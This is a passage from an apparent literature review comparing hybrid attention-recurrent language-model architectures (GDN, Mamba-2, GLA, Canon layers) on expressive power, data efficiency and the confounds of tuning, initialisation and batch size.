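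### Expressive power as an explanation

A hybrid can represent functions that neither of its parts can. In one task, a program rearranges a set of pointers and then reads the value at one of them, which requires both state tracking and lookup. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can do this and a pure GDN cannot. Their proof that a pure transformer cannot either relies on a standard conjecture about circuits. But such problems are rare in ordinary text, so it isn't obvious why this ability would let a hybrid learn from fewer tokens.

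Their explanation starts from a model by Michaud and colleagues, in which predicting text consists of many small tasks. The kth most common task has frequency proportional to k^{−(a+1)}, and a network learns it after seeing T tokens that involve it. After D tokens, the network has learned about (D/T)^{1/(a+1)} tasks, and the loss from the remaining tasks falls like (T/D)^{a/(a+1)}, which is the data term of the scaling law.

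Merrill and colleagues also assume that an architecture cannot express a fraction ε of the tasks. It can still approximate those tasks with something like a lookup table, but this takes a larger number of tokens, T′. Under this assumption, greater expressive power lowers B and leaves the exponent β unchanged, as in their fits. For example, if the hybrid can express every task and the transformer cannot express 10% of them, the measured values of B would imply that an inexpressible task takes nearly 50 times as many examples as an expressible one.

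The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that inexpressible tasks need more data to learn. It derives consequences for the loss curve from that assumption.

The experiments give mixed support. Without negative eigenvalues, which GDN needs for robust state tracking, the hybrid's accuracy on the pointer task fell from nearly perfect to 57% with 128 swaps. The same change made almost no difference on ordinary benchmarks. At the 1-billion scale, the average scores in bits per byte (lower is better) were:

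| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| GDN hybrid, negative eigenvalues allowed | 0.669 |
| GDN hybrid, positive eigenvalues only | 0.667 |
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 0.698 |

The Mamba-2 result fits the theory, because Mamba-2 is less expressive than GDN, but the eigenvalue result counts against the theory. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that GDN may help for another reason, such as more stable training, or may have some expressive advantage even without negative eigenvalues.

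### Hybrids with little or no saving

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found almost no difference in data efficiency between a transformer and six hybrids that alternated full attention with another kind of layer. Three hybrids used attention over a short window, and three used recurrent layers, including Mamba-2 and GDN. The models in the main study had 15 to 104 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, and trained on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. The fitted loss curves of all seven architectures nearly coincided.

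With Merrill and colleagues' values of B, a hybrid of the largest size in that study would have a loss about 0.07 lower at 10 billion tokens and 0.04 lower at 100 billion. Gaps this small are easy to miss between plotted curves, so the two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They also used different text, model sizes and proportions of attention.

The hybrids did differ in how quickly they learned to use long contexts. With little training, those with a large attention window lagged well behind, but the gaps shrank as training continued. Qiao and colleagues then limited the recurrent layers of trained models to about the last 2,048 tokens. This barely changed the long-context results, whereas limiting the full-attention layers made them much worse. The recurrent layers therefore carried little long-range information.

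*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) covers 72 models, half with 340 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Language modelling scores stayed stable as the proportion of attention layers changed, while recall improved with more attention layers. The recurrent layers that worked best alone were not always the best in a hybrid.

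### Mixing neighbouring tokens

Some of the benefit of elaborate recurrent layers may come from a much simpler operation. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Half of the comparisons included Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. They increase a transformer's parameter count by less than 0.2%.

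Canon layers helped transformers at every size. At 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 67.7, and the model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the plain transformer's best MMLU accuracy. That saving is similar to Olmo Hybrid's, and it required no recurrence. GDN layers normally include a short convolution that also mixes neighbouring tokens, so local mixing could account for part of the hybrid's advantage. Merrill and colleagues varied GDN's output gate and eigenvalues, but not this convolution.

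Allen-Zhu also compared GDN with gated linear attention (GLA), which simply accumulates information in a fading state, using the same division of parameters and the same state size for both. Without the extra Canon layers, GDN was better at every size. With them, the two models' benchmark averages were within 0.3 points of each other, and GLA also outscored the transformers on these benchmarks. GLA still failed to retrieve facts reliably from a context of 500 tokens, so the benchmark average did not reflect the weakness of recurrent models at lookup.

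### Small, fixed data sets

In large pretraining runs, extra tokens usually mean both new data and more training steps, so a model could need fewer tokens because it has lower estimation error or because it optimises faster. Letting models read a fixed data set repeatedly separates the two effects better. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition that does this. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), its standard tracks limit training to 10 or 100 million words, read ten times, but do not limit compute.

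*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the compute entries used and their performance, even with limited training data. The strongest entry in the two standard text-only tracks, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. A later entry, in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), replaces self-attention with the recurrent layer of xLSTM and keeps the rest of the training pipeline compatible with transformers, so the two layers can be compared directly under the same word limits.

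### Gates in models of similar power

Models with similar formal power can also learn very differently from the same data. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, tested this on artificial sequences from a random grammar instead of text. Each visible symbol could stand for one of 40 hidden states, and the model had to work out which from the context. The second task put random noise between the symbols, and the third added symbols that broke the grammar's rules.

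In GLA, separate gates control how much of the old state the model keeps and how much it writes. In Mamba and Mamba-2, a single gate controls both, so the model forgets more when it writes more. All three are diagonal and have non-negative multipliers, so the limits that Sarrof and colleagues proved apply to each of them. After training on 200,000 sequences, the largest versions, with about 67 to 90 million parameters, had these accuracies:

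| Model | Numbers in the state | Hidden states | With noise | With misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 52,000 | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Mamba | 166,000 | 89% | 71% | 63% |
| Mamba-2 | 332,000 | 92% | 67% | 64% |
| DeltaNet | 105,000 | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| GDN | 210,000 | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Transformer | grows with the input | 86% | 77% | 67% |

Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute GLA's lower scores to its independent gates. But GLA's state was also less than a sixth of the size of Mamba-2's, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The evidence on forgetting is more convincing. DeltaNet can erase only one direction of its state at each step, and GDN, which can fade the whole state at once, did far better on all three tasks. GDN had twice DeltaNet's state size, but DeltaNet did worse than GLA despite having twice GLA's state size, so size alone doesn't explain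 DeltaNet's scores.

The ranking changed again when the gaps between symbols were longer. The models had trained with at most 10 noise vectors between symbols. When tested with up to 100, the transformer fell close to chance, while GDN was more accurate. The study used only one training set size, so it measures accuracy after a fixed amount of data, not how many sequences each model needs to reach a given accuracy.

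### Architecture, tuning, initialisation and optimiser

Tuning can matter more than architecture. Allen-Zhu's plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than a transformer that Nvidia trained on the same data with the same token budget. At that size, adding Canon layers raised the score by only 0.8 points, though on a slightly different set of benchmarks. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Allen-Zhu found that most differences between architectures disappeared once every model was carefully tuned. The largest models in the Mamba-3 comparison are close to that scale, so the small differences in that comparison could also depend on tuning.

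Identical training settings may still suit one architecture better than another. Merrill and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for all their models. Beck and colleagues started both architectures from a recipe developed for xLSTM, then tuned the learning rate at selected sizes.

Models that read the same number of tokens may also receive different numbers of weight updates. Allen-Zhu trained recurrent models with smaller batches and two to three times as many updates as the transformers, which probably favoured the recurrent models. When Beck and colleagues doubled the batch size at a fixed compute budget, the loss rose because the models received fewer updates.

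Studies that compare architectures often compare their initialisations as well. Canon layers start with larger weights than the short convolutions already built into recurrent models, so their benefit could come partly from the starting values and partly from their position in the network. Repeating runs with different random seeds would at least show how much results vary by chance, but training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000. Allen-Zhu therefore ran each model at two or three learning rates instead of repeating seeds.
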